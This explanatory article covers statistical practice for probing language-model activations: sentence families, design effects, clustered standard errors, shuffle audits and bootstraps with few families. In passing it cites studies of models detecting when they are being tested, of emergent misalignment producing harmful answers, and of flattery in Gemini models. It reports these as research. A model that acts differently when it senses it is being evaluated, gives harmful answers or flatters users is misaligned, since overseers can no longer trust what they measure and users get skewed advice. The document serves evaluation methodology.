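# Family-clustered statistics, label-shuffle audits and positive controls in activation-probing experiments on language models

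## What does a probing experiment measure, and why do its sentences come in families?

Probing is a way to find out what information a language model's internal computation carries. A researcher runs the model on a set of sentences, saves the vectors of numbers it computes along the way (its activations), and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each sentence from them. If the probe predicts well on sentences outside its training set, the property can be read from the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes for parts of speech and grammatical dependencies. More recent experiments probe for truth, the correctness of computer code, or signs that a prompt belongs to a test.

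Researchers usually create the sentences for these experiments by writing a template or scenario and producing many variants of it. Each set of variants forms a family of similar sentences, so statistics that treat every sentence as independent evidence misestimate the uncertainty. Family-clustered statistics compute uncertainty from whole families instead. Two further checks test the measurement itself. A label-shuffle audit reruns the analysis on shuffled labels, where it should find no effect, and a positive control runs it on a case where the researcher knows the effect is present.

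### One experiment, step by step

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a small probing experiment that includes every stage. It used 100 prompts involving a conflict of values. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, had replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question and answered the other 58. The experiment tested whether the model's activations already separate the two groups before the first word of the reply.

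A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the main channel between layers, the residual stream, as a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Each token therefore has a vector at each layer, and the experimenter has to choose which to read. The Llama experiment read the vector of the prompt's last token at every fourth of the model's 80 layers. Other experiments read the vector of the closing punctuation mark or average the vectors of all the tokens in a response.

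Each saved vector held 8,192 numbers. The probe was a logistic regression, which turns a vector $h$ into a probability that the property is present:

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to give the correct labels high probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The common alternative, which needs no such fitting, averages the activations of each class, subtracts one average from the other to get a direction $\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$, and scores a new sentence by $\theta\cdot h$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue for this difference of class means because the direction found by logistic regression can tilt away from the one that encodes the property when an unrelated feature partly overlaps with that encoding direction.

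With 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, a linear probe fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal, so it must be judged on held-out data. Cross-validation makes the most of a small dataset by using every item for both training and testing. The data are split into, say, five parts (folds), and a probe trained on four of them is scored on the fifth. This is repeated for each fold, so every item is scored by a probe that did not train on it. The Llama experimenters did this and chose the penalty strength by a second round of cross-validation inside each training set, so the scored items did not influence that choice.

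Accuracy is the share of held-out items that the probe gets right, and it has to be compared with the chance level. A probe that always guessed "answer" would be right on 58 of the 100 prompts. The experimenters therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two classes, for which chance is 0.5. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the probe chooses among nine candidate sentences, so chance is one in nine if all are equally common.

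AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of a cut-off between "yes" and "no". It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, prefer it to accuracy when the classes are unequal in size, and write it as a count over all pairs of one positive and one negative:

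$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big).$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the sets of positive and negative examples, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are their sizes, and $s$ is the probe's score. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the class sizes.

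Researchers don't know beforehand which layer represents a property best, so they fit a probe at each layer and compare the results. This is called a layer scan, and the main reported effect usually comes from the best layer. For Llama, balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76 it stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, with a peak of 0.866, so the choice of layer within that range hardly matters.

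*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tabulates layer scans for 20 models, using probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, the best of 47 layers has an AUROC of 0.81, while the average over all layers is 0.51. The paper interprets a large gap like this as evidence that the signal is local to certain layers. That may be right, but the other 46 layers average about 0.50, and the highest of 47 noisy scores scattered around 0.5 would also be above 0.5. The peak and the average alone can't show whether the gap comes from a local signal or from noise.

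*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, and kept the best one per dataset by AUROC. Wang and colleagues chose their layer on a separate development set, so this choice did not inflate the reported score. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed code-writing models for whether a generated program would pass its tests. They acknowledge that they took the maximum over layers without a separate holdout. When they reconstructed their layer curves, the peak moved to a different layer in five of six models.

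The final number measures only how well a simple rule recovers the label from one vector. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model may not use a property that a probe can read. The probe may also be reading a different property from the one the researcher had in mind, since it can use anything in the text that correlates with the label. The Llama experimenters trained the same kind of probe on activations from Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the replies, and the probe still reached 0.72. The prompts that drew clarifying questions were more ambiguous as texts, and any competent model's activations reflect that.

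### Why researchers write sentences in families

One defence is to hold everything else constant. Marks and Tegmark built each of their datasets of true and false statements from a fixed template on one topic, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Another template, "x is larger than y", produced 1,980 statements, including the false "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Sentence structure and subject barely vary within each dataset, so they cannot explain why the true statements separate from the false ones.

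Minimal pairs take this further, with two sentences that differ in one word, which decides the label. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, use pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Wang and colleagues automatically made partners for 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, partly because sentences with human grammaticality judgements are scarce and expensive.

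Paraphrases, by contrast, vary the wording while keeping the meaning roughly constant, so that a probe cannot rely on a single phrasing. They can also be generated in large numbers. In *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, Bedratyuk (2026) generated more than 300,000 sentences by filling the word slots of three template families, though the study was of sentence embeddings (one vector per sentence from a dedicated encoder), not language-model activations.

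A sentence family is the set of all sentences built from one template, scenario, source item or minimal pair. Few papers use the word "family". *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) has 1,000 "items" in three versions each, and computes its errors from the 1,000 items because the versions share their vocabulary. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* groups its folds by source passage. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups by scenario type, and each fold holds out one type with all its questions and narrative variants. It also runs Chinese and English separately so that a translation of a held-out scenario cannot enter the training data. Translations tell the same story with almost no words in common, so where a family ends is partly a matter of judgement.

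Besides the property under study, members of a family share words, topic, length, punctuation and layout, all of which affect the activations. In LLaMA-2-7B, Marks and Tegmark found that number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. When they took activations at the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together, whether they were true or false.

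Such traces are a problem when they correlate with the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) contrasts benchmark questions with casual requests from ordinary use, and reports that models easily distinguish the two with almost 100% accuracy through format alone, even though the experimenters had matched the two sets for length.

### Labels that belong to the family and labels that vary inside it

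A family-level label is the same for every member of a family, while a within-family label differs between members. The emergency requests below are invented, and the two statements about cities come from Marks and Tegmark.

| Kind of label | Two sentences from one family | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Family-level | My son has swallowed a battery; what should I do? | emergency |
| | My neighbour has swallowed drain cleaner; what should I do? | emergency |
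| Within-family | The city of Toronto is in Canada. | true |
| | The city of Chicago is in Canada. | false |

In the emergency family, the word "swallowed" predicts the label as well as urgency does. The researcher has made one labelling decision whether the family has twenty variants or two hundred, and needs other families to tell whether the probe has picked up more than the vocabulary. In the city family, the probe cannot use the shared template to predict the label, because the template is identical on both sides of the comparison.

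Within-family labels permit a stricter score, which compares members of the same family only with each other. Miglani and colleagues count how often a passing program outranks a failing one written for the same problem, then average over problems. An easy problem raises the scores of all its programs alike, so it cannot explain why the passing ones rank higher.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison for a probe that predicts, from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, whether a model will solve a logic question. The AUROC was 0.758 over answers to all questions together. Question difficulty could account for much of that, because on 1,164 further questions, the model's confidence in its own words plus a few simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. The probe also scored a correct answer higher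 than an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time. Difficulty is equal within each pair, so this is stronger evidence about the activations, though it comes from only 73 held-out pairs.

The kind of label also determines what a researcher should shuffle in an audit and whether a careless split of the data inflates or deflates the score.

### A running example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish emergencies from routine requests. She writes 24 templates, 12 for each class, and fills each one in 20 ways. The sentences from one template form a family and share a label, so she has 480 sentences in 24 families. She uses grouped cross-validation, which keeps each family within a single fold, so the probe that scores a sentence was not trained on any sentence from the same family. Held-out accuracy is 0.60, or 288 of 480 sentences correct, compared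 with 240 expected by chance.

The 0.60 can mislead her in three separate ways.

The probe will tend to get twenty requests about swallowed objects right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than twenty independent trials would. Treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. The design effect measures how much evidence is lost because the results are correlated.

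If she had split the data at random by sentence, the training set would have contained sentences from the same families as the test sentences. This family leakage would have changed the score itself. Grouped folds prevent it, provided she drew the family boundaries correctly.

A fault in the pipeline can produce a false effect or hide a real one. For example, the activations may come from the wrong token, the labels may be misaligned, or the layer may have been chosen using the test scores.

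Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, encountered all three in one project. The project trained a probe to detect when a model, asked to split a biography into single claims, overrides a year in the text with what it remembers. The training examples came in near-identical pairs with opposite labels. At one layer, held-out accuracy was 0.244, far below chance, when rows were split at random, and 0.56 when pairs were kept together. Yen also found a pipeline fault, a duplicated start-of-text token.

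Clustering barely changed Yen's intervals, because the 67 positive cases came from 63 different people. The AUROC interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering by person and 0.863 to 0.940 without. But both intervals were for a probe trained under the old row-level split, and correct clustering did not reveal the problem with that split. With pairs kept together, the AUROC at the same layer was 0.82, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.86, entirely below both earlier intervals.

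Other experiments also fixed one problem and still had another. Kirin removed family leakage by splitting by question, but separately had to correct a scorer that had learned to favour whichever answer came first. Miglani and colleagues grouped their folds properly, but their bootstrap (an interval from resampling the data) merged repeated draws of the same problem, which defeats the purpose of resampling. They acknowledge this and make no significance claims from it.

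These checks go by several names in the literature. Rerunning an analysis on scrambled labels is called a "permutation test" in *From Behavior to Mechanism* and a "label-shuffling null test" in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). Li and Kim call a probe trained on shuffled labels a "null probe", and Yen also counts random directions as null probes. "Shuffle audit" describes the practice but is not an established term.

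Hewitt and Liang's closely related "control tasks" assign each word type a random label and keep it wherever the word occurs, so each word is in effect a family with a random label. A linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on these labels, compared with 97.2% on real parts of speech. It could memorise the random labels because most words in the test data had also occurred in training.

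## How much evidence do reused families really supply?

The researcher with 24 templates has 480 scored sentences and an accuracy of 0.60. The textbook standard error is $\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4/480}=0.022$, which puts her result about 4.5 standard errors above chance. If the sentences were independent, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 experiments. They aren't independent, because the probe tends to get sentences from the same template right or wrong together.

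### From correlation to an effective sample size

Let the score $s$ be 1 for a sentence the probe gets right and 0 for one it gets wrong. There are $K$ families of $m$ sentences each, so there are $n=Km$ sentences in total. Every score has variance $\sigma^2$. Two scores from the same family have correlation $\rho$, the intra-family correlation, and scores from different families are uncorrelated.

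The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here that means $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$, plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $n(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different sentences within a family. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sentences that would yield the same precision.

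With $m=20$ and $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is $1+19\times0.3=6.7$, so the 480 sentences provide about as much information as 72 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{6.7}$, from 0.022 to 0.058, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.50 shrinks from 4.5 standard errors to 1.7. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71, which includes the chance level of 0.50. This interval is slightly too narrow, because the normal approximation is unreliable with only 24 families.

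Writing more variants per template barely helps, because the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of $K/\rho$, here 80, as $m$ grows. With 200 variants per template instead of 20, the researcher would have 4,800 sentences, equivalent to about 79 independent ones. If she instead spread 480 sentences over 48 templates, with ten variants each, they would be equivalent to about 130.

Much weaker correlations also matter. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the correction to safety benchmarks built from templates and paraphrases. At $\rho=0.1$, families of 25 give a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample is about 70% smaller than the nominal one. Kaur also warns that the effective sample size is a first-order heuristic. It describes a variance, so an analyst can't treat "72 sentences" as an actual count in an exact binomial formula.

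### Estimating the correlation from family means

The value 0.3 has to be estimated from data, mostly from the probe's accuracy on each family. Suppose that accuracy is 0.95 on six templates, 0.75 on another six, 0.50 on another six and 0.20 on the last six. The average is still 0.60.

If the sentences were independent, family accuracies would still scatter a little, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The actual standard deviation is 0.29. To turn the excess into a correlation, let $B$ be the variance of the 24 family means and $W$ the average variance of scores inside a family. Part of $B$ is noise from having only $m$ sentences per family, and that part is about $W/m$. The remainder is the genuine variation between families, and $\rho$ is its share of the total:

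$$\hat\rho=\frac{B-W/m}{(B-W/m)+W}=\frac{0.0822-0.0085}{0.0737+0.1697}\approx 0.30.$$

When the families are of equal size, the researcher can get the standard error even more simply by treating the 24 family accuracies as her data and computing their ordinary standard error, $\sqrt{B/K}=0.059$. She doesn't need $\rho$ for this, though she does need it to plan how many templates the next experiment should have.

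The design effect needs a correction when families differ in size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces $m$ with $\sum m_k^2/\sum m_k$, which gives large families more weight because they contain more pairs. Suppose half of the 24 templates had 5 variants and half had 35. The mean size would still be 20, but the weighted size would be 31.25, and at $\rho=0.3$ the 480 sentences would be equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

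A difference between the two classes can also distort the estimate. If the probe is biased towards "emergency", all twelve emergency templates will score higher than the routine ones, and the formula will count that gap as variation between families. But the researcher fixed the split at twelve and twelve, so the gap would recur in any new set of templates. She should therefore estimate the correlation within each class. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, does the equivalent for its two groups of prompts and notes that pooling them would penalise large effects the most.

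The value of $\rho$ also depends on the quantity being measured, even within one dataset. Noonan scored about 1,000 passages drawn as whole documents and found that they gave as much information as 217 independent passages for estimating the median score, but as much as 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. In another test, on reading-comprehension questions, the raw scores of questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of −0.003. The correlation was 0.064 when Noonan recorded only whether each score fell below a high cut-off. So a probe's raw outputs may look independent within a family while its right and wrong answers do not, and $\rho$ has to be estimated from the quantity that the experiment reports.

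### The clustered standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that handles unequal families and needs no separate estimate of $\rho$. He wrote it for benchmark questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. With $s_{i,k}$ for the score of sentence $i$ in family $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\Big(\mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,k}-\bar s)(s_{j,k}-\bar s)\Big)^{1/2}.$$

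The first term is the ordinary squared standard error, which treats every sentence as independent. The triple sum multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for each pair of different members in a family, then adds these products across all families. Pairs on the same side of the mean increase the sum, and pairs on opposite sides reduce it.

For the family accuracies above, the naive term is 0.0005 and the cross-products add 0.0028. The square root of their sum gives a standard error of 0.057. This is slightly below the 0.059 from the family means because Miller's formula doesn't correct for the small number of families. Templates on which the probe did very badly increase the standard error as much as those on which it did very well.

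If members of a family always get identical scores, the formula reduces to the standard error of $K$ observations, one per family. For an accuracy of 0.60 with 24 families, that would be 0.10. If members are independent, the cross-products average to zero, leaving the naive error. Real data usually fall between these limits. Miller computed both errors for Anthropic models on existing benchmarks and found that their ratio varied widely. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. That ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same question, so translations can be as strongly correlated as the family members in the running example.

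The formula works for accuracy or any other average of per-sentence scores. AUROC is not such an average because it compares sentences across families, so analysts usually resample whole families instead. The formula also treats the trained probe as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from training on other templates.

### Row counts and evidence in recent studies

Several papers from 2026 publish enough detail to compare their row counts with how much evidence those rows supplied. Most of them measure the text models write rather than how well probes perform on model activations, but the calculation is the same.

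| Data | Rows | Families | ρ | Design effect | Effective rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 480 | 24 | 0.30 | 6.7 | 72 |
| MGSM, from Miller's errors | 2,500 | 250 | 0.28 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 | 120 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 407 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | 8,830 | 350 | 0.171 | 5.15 | 1,716 |

Large effects can survive a correction for reused prompts, even though the correction makes the estimates less precise than first reported. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models by putting the same 350 prompts to eight model variants under three sets of instructions. It first analysed all 8,830 responses as independent, then acknowledged that this made its intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between model generations survived a prompt-by-prompt comparison. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish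 User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated survey respondents share between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, because four demographic attributes define each respondent. Clustering by prompt made the median interval 2.27 times wider, but all twenty intervals still excluded zero.

Borderline results are more likely to lose significance when related items are grouped. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studies why a model trained on a narrow set of bad advice starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. In one experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing a particular set of directions in the model's weights and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for harmful answers. The one-sided p-value was 0.033 over 195 test items. Those items came from 75 prompts, and treating each prompt as one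 unit raised the p-value to 0.052, even though the estimated effect was larger.

Rows outnumber families by more where Nadaf samples many answers to each question. A headline rate of 27.7% harmful answers comes from 2,100 answers to 83 prompts. Its interval, computed over prompts, is 21.3% to 34.6%, and treating the answers as independent would narrow it to roughly 26% to 30%. The main result, a fall from 27.7% to zero after an intervention on the activations, is far too large for the choice of interval to matter.

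The most extreme case is *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026), which aimed to classify the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda. A generator wrapped each hand-written complaint in different greetings, time expressions and closing lines. One sentence about a fever and a rash produced 446 rows, all labelled urgent because the original was. Bayizere counts them as "one observation, not 446". The evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences, and an automatic check that counts sentences instead of rows returned no verdict on it.

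Counting each sentence once assumes a within-family correlation of $\rho=1$, which may be too strict. Capitalisation alone changed the predicted urgency of 31.5% of inputs in one of Bayizere's models, so the wording around a complaint can probably change an answer too. But a lower correlation would not make the evaluation adequate. At $\rho=0.3$, nine families supply at most 30 effective observations, however many rows the generator adds. The generator had made a million rows in 130 seconds for an earlier requirement, but new complaints had to come from people who speak the language.

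Published results sometimes count prompts rather than responses. Kaur discusses a disclosure for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and 4 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. These figures give a usable rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But a user receives single responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful than a refusal.

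### When families make an estimate more precise

All of these corrections widen the error. With within-family labels, clustering can do the opposite.

Take 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement from the same template, and ask how much higher the probe scores the true ones. A score contains something the pair shares, such as its topic, and something specific to the statement. Subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part. If single scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ within a pair, then

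$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{K},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference over the $K$ pairs. An analyst who ignored the pairing would leave out the factor $1-\rho$. With $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.8$ and an average difference of 0.2, the naive standard error is 0.141 and the difference looks like noise, at 1.4 standard errors. The correct standard error is 0.063, which makes it 3.2.

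A single formula covers this case and the emergency templates. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, trace it to earlier work in econometrics by Kloek and Moulton. For equal families, the variance of an estimated difference between two labels changes by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_{\text{score}}\,\rho_{\text{label}},$$

in which the second correlation measures how alike the labels are within a family. (Abadie and colleagues print $N/C$, the average family size, in place of $m-1$, which makes little difference for large families.) When a whole family has one label, $\rho_{\text{label}}=1$ and the factor is the design effect. In a true/false pair, $\rho_{\text{label}}=-1$ and the factor is $1-\rho$. A family of twenty with ten true and ten false statements has a label correlation of $-1/19$, and the factor is again $1-\rho$.

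Accuracy can behave the same way. A probe that reads only the topic of a sentence, and gives both members of every pair the same answer, would get exactly one right in each pair. Its accuracy would be 0.50 in every sample of pairs, with no sampling error. The two correctness scores in a pair would have a correlation of −1, and the negative cross-products in Miller's formula would cancel the naive term.

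Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step on insecure code pushes the model towards harmful answers, then repeated the measurement with the same code presented as teaching material. Across 75 prompts, the two measurements correlated at 0.99, and the difference between them was only about 7% of their shared level. If both vary by similar amounts across prompts, pairing cuts the standard error to about a tenth of its unpaired value. The paired interval comfortably excluded zero, but an unpaired comparison would probably have missed the effect.

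*Who Gets Named* had both situations in one dataset. Comparisons between groups of prompts needed the design-effect correction. Because every model had answered every prompt, applying that correction to comparisons between models would have adjusted the uncertainty in the wrong direction.

Subtracting scores within pairs removes only the score level that a family shares. If a probe separates true from false statements well for cities but badly for numbers, ten pairs from the city template will all show large differences, so those differences are correlated. Miller therefore gives a version of his formula that applies the cross-products to the paired differences, which keeps the template as the unit after pairing.

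### Which families the error bar is about

The design effect comes from survey sampling, where interviewers visit several households in one neighbourhood to save travel. The statistician Leslie Kish wrote the standard treatment in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to text classifiers evaluated on several texts by the same person.

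The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem for language experiments in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers would test many participants on a short list of words, allow for differences between participants, and then draw conclusions about words in general. Clark objected that the words were also a sample, so without a term for the variation between words, a significant result applied only to the words on the list. A probing experiment with 24 templates repeats the mistake if the researcher claims that the model represents urgency but computes the error as though no other templates could exist.

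Stuart Hurlbert (1984) used the term pseudoreplication for a related error in ecology, in which an experimenter measures one plot or tank many times and counts the measurements as independent replicates. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite Hurlbert in designing a benchmark of cultural values, and use each short scenario, rather than each response, as the unit of analysis.

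Abadie and colleagues argue that the decision to cluster standard errors should depend on the design of the study, and that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason to do it. In their view, clustering is warranted if the population of interest contains groups that are missing from the sample, or if whole groups received the same treatment (in a probing experiment, the same label). If neither is true, the analyst should not cluster, even if clustering would change the standard errors a great deal.

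Their simulation has a population of ten million units in 100 groups. A coin flip decides whether each unit is treated, and the treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The analyst samples about 1% of the units at random. Within-group correlations are only 0.001 for both the treatment and the residuals, yet the clustered standard error is 0.100, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary one. Over 10,000 repeated samples, the ordinary intervals were accurate and the clustered ones were much too wide, because every sample included all 100 groups.

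The result depends on that last fact. If the 100 groups had been drawn at random from thousands, the average effect would vary from draw to draw with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$, and the clustered figure would be correct. Either standard error can therefore be correct for the same data, and no calculation on the data alone can determine which one is.

The argument applies well to probing. For the emergency templates, both answers are yes, because people describe emergencies in many ways that the researcher never wrote down and each template has a single label. She should therefore cluster. Suppose instead that she only wanted to know how the probe performs on 24 fixed forms in one product, with new details filled in each time. Variation between forms would then no longer contribute to the standard error, which would be 0.019 with the family accuracies above. Her 0.60 would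 be well above 0.50 for those forms, but she could not attribute it to urgency, since the two kinds of form also differ in vocabulary. The correlation still matters because it determines how much a justified correction changes the standard error.

In practice, a researcher writes her own templates rather than drawing them at random. Miller describes the population behind a benchmark as hypothetical and unseen, and the clustered standard error relies on the same assumption. It accounts for chance differences among templates of the kind she writes, but not for habits of phrasing that all 24 share and another author's templates would not.

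She also has to decide how broad a family is. If three of her templates describe someone swallowing something, the scenario may be a better unit than the template. Noonan faces the same problem with reading-comprehension questions, whose paragraphs come from longer articles. Abadie and colleagues warn that grouping too broadly can make the standard error needlessly large, so the broadest grouping isn't always the safest. Broader grouping also leaves fewer units. Her 24 templates might reduce to eight scenarios, and eight numbers are too few to estimate a variance well.

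## Which interval or test works when there are few families?

The simplest method that works with 24 families is a t-test on the family accuracies, which have a mean of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.059. For a 95% interval, the researcher multiplies the standard error by 2.07 instead of the usual 1.96. The larger multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution with 23 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of families. The interval runs from 0.48 to 0.72, and the t-test against 0.50 gives t = 1.71 and a two-sided p-value of 0.10.

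This t-test assumes that the templates are independent and that their accuracies are roughly normally distributed. Sentences within a template can be correlated in any way, because the test uses only each template's average accuracy.

Cluster-robust standard errors reach the same answer from the individual sentences. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, uses a version that, for $K$ families and $n$ sentences with scores $s_i$, is

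$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{i\in k}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}.$$

This is Miller's clustered error written more compactly, with an extra factor of $K/(K-1)$. When families are of equal size, it equals the standard error of the family means, and the t cut-off with $K-1$ degrees of freedom again gives an interval of 0.48 to 0.72.

### Why the uncorrected error is too small

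Miller's formula measures deviations from the sample mean, which fits the sampled families better than the true mean does. The estimated variance is therefore too small on average, by a factor of $(K-1)/K$, and the extra factor corrects this.

The larger problem is that the variance estimate is noisy when there are few families. If family accuracies are normally distributed, the estimate has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 29% for 24 families and 53% for eight. In some experiments the standard error is far too small, so an accuracy that differs from chance only by luck appears to be many standard errors from chance. The t-distribution allows for this by using a larger cut-off than the normal distribution.

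The table shows the false-positive rate of Miller's formula with the usual cut-off of 1.96. The nominal rate is 5%, and the calculation assumes equal families with normally distributed accuracies.

| Families | Correct t cut-off | False positives with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 15% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 11% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 9% |
| 24 | 2.07 | 7% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 6% |

Economists encountered this problem when comparing a small number of states or schools. In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) found that with five to thirty clusters, standard tests with a nominal 5% error rate could reject a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time. (Miller here is the economist Douglas Miller, not the author of the benchmark formula.) In a later guide, Cameron and Miller (2015) write that "few" can mean fewer than 20 clusters or fewer than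 50, depending on the data, even when the clusters are equal in size.

### Resampling whole families

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The researcher draws 24 templates with replacement from her 24, so some appear several times and about nine don't appear. She keeps every sentence of each drawn template, counts a template drawn twice as two families, and computes the score. She repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as her interval. Because she needs no variance formula, she can use the same procedure for AUROC, as long as each draw contains twelve emergency and twelve routine templates.

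The bootstrap does not solve the problem of few families. For her accuracy, it gives an interval of about 0.49 to 0.71, slightly narrower than the t interval because the bootstrap lacks both corrections.

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models protect users from rental scams. Their benchmark has 20 scenario families with 15 variants each, and they resampled whole families. When they compared two models, they used the same draw of families for both to preserve the pairing. They also measured the share of interventions that identified the right problem, recomputing both the numerator and the denominator in every draw.

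For Llama 3.1 8B, the clustered interval for the intervention rate was more than twice as wide as an interval that treated the 240 scam cases as independent. For GPT-4.1-mini, the clustered interval was slightly narrower, perhaps because the model's responses depended on the type of scam and every family contained the same types.

The bootstrap fails completely when every family gives the same result. In the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B never intervened, so every resampled dataset also had a rate of zero, and the reported 95% interval was 0.0 to 0.0. But a model that intervened at least once in 10% of all possible scenario families would still have a 12% chance of showing no intervention in a sample of 20 families. The bootstrap interval is also misleadingly narrow for a probe that scores perfectly on every test family.

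The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller recommend for small numbers of clusters, tests whether the true accuracy equals a chosen value, here 0.50. The researcher subtracts 0.50 from each template's accuracy, so 0.95 becomes +0.45 and 0.20 becomes −0.30. She then tosses a coin for each template, reverses the sign of its deviation on tails, and computes t from the 24 new numbers. All the sentences in a template change sign together, which preserves their correlation. The p-value is the share of coin-toss patterns with a t at least as far from zero as her 1.71. Computing t for all $2^{24}$ patterns, about 16.8 million, gives a p-value of 0.11.

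To get an interval, she can repeat the test with other values in place of 0.50 and keep those it doesn't reject. The method assumes that a template is as likely to fall a given distance above the supposed value as below it. With five families there are only 32 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and no result can be significant at 5%. With six families, the minimum is 0.031.

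### Modelling the differences between families

A mixed-effects model writes each score as a sum of parts. For one probe, the score of sentence $i$ in family $k$ is

$$s_{i,k}=\mu+u_k+\varepsilon_{i,k},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, $u_k$ is the family's own deviation from it and $\varepsilon_{i,k}$ is the remainder. Software estimates the variance of $u_k$ between families and derives the standard error of $\mu$ from it. With equal families and a single probe this normally reproduces the t-test on family means. The model is more useful when families differ in size or when several probes score the same sentences. Few families still require a correction, and the usual ones, named after Satterthwaite and after Kenward and Roger, estimate suitable degrees of freedom from the data.

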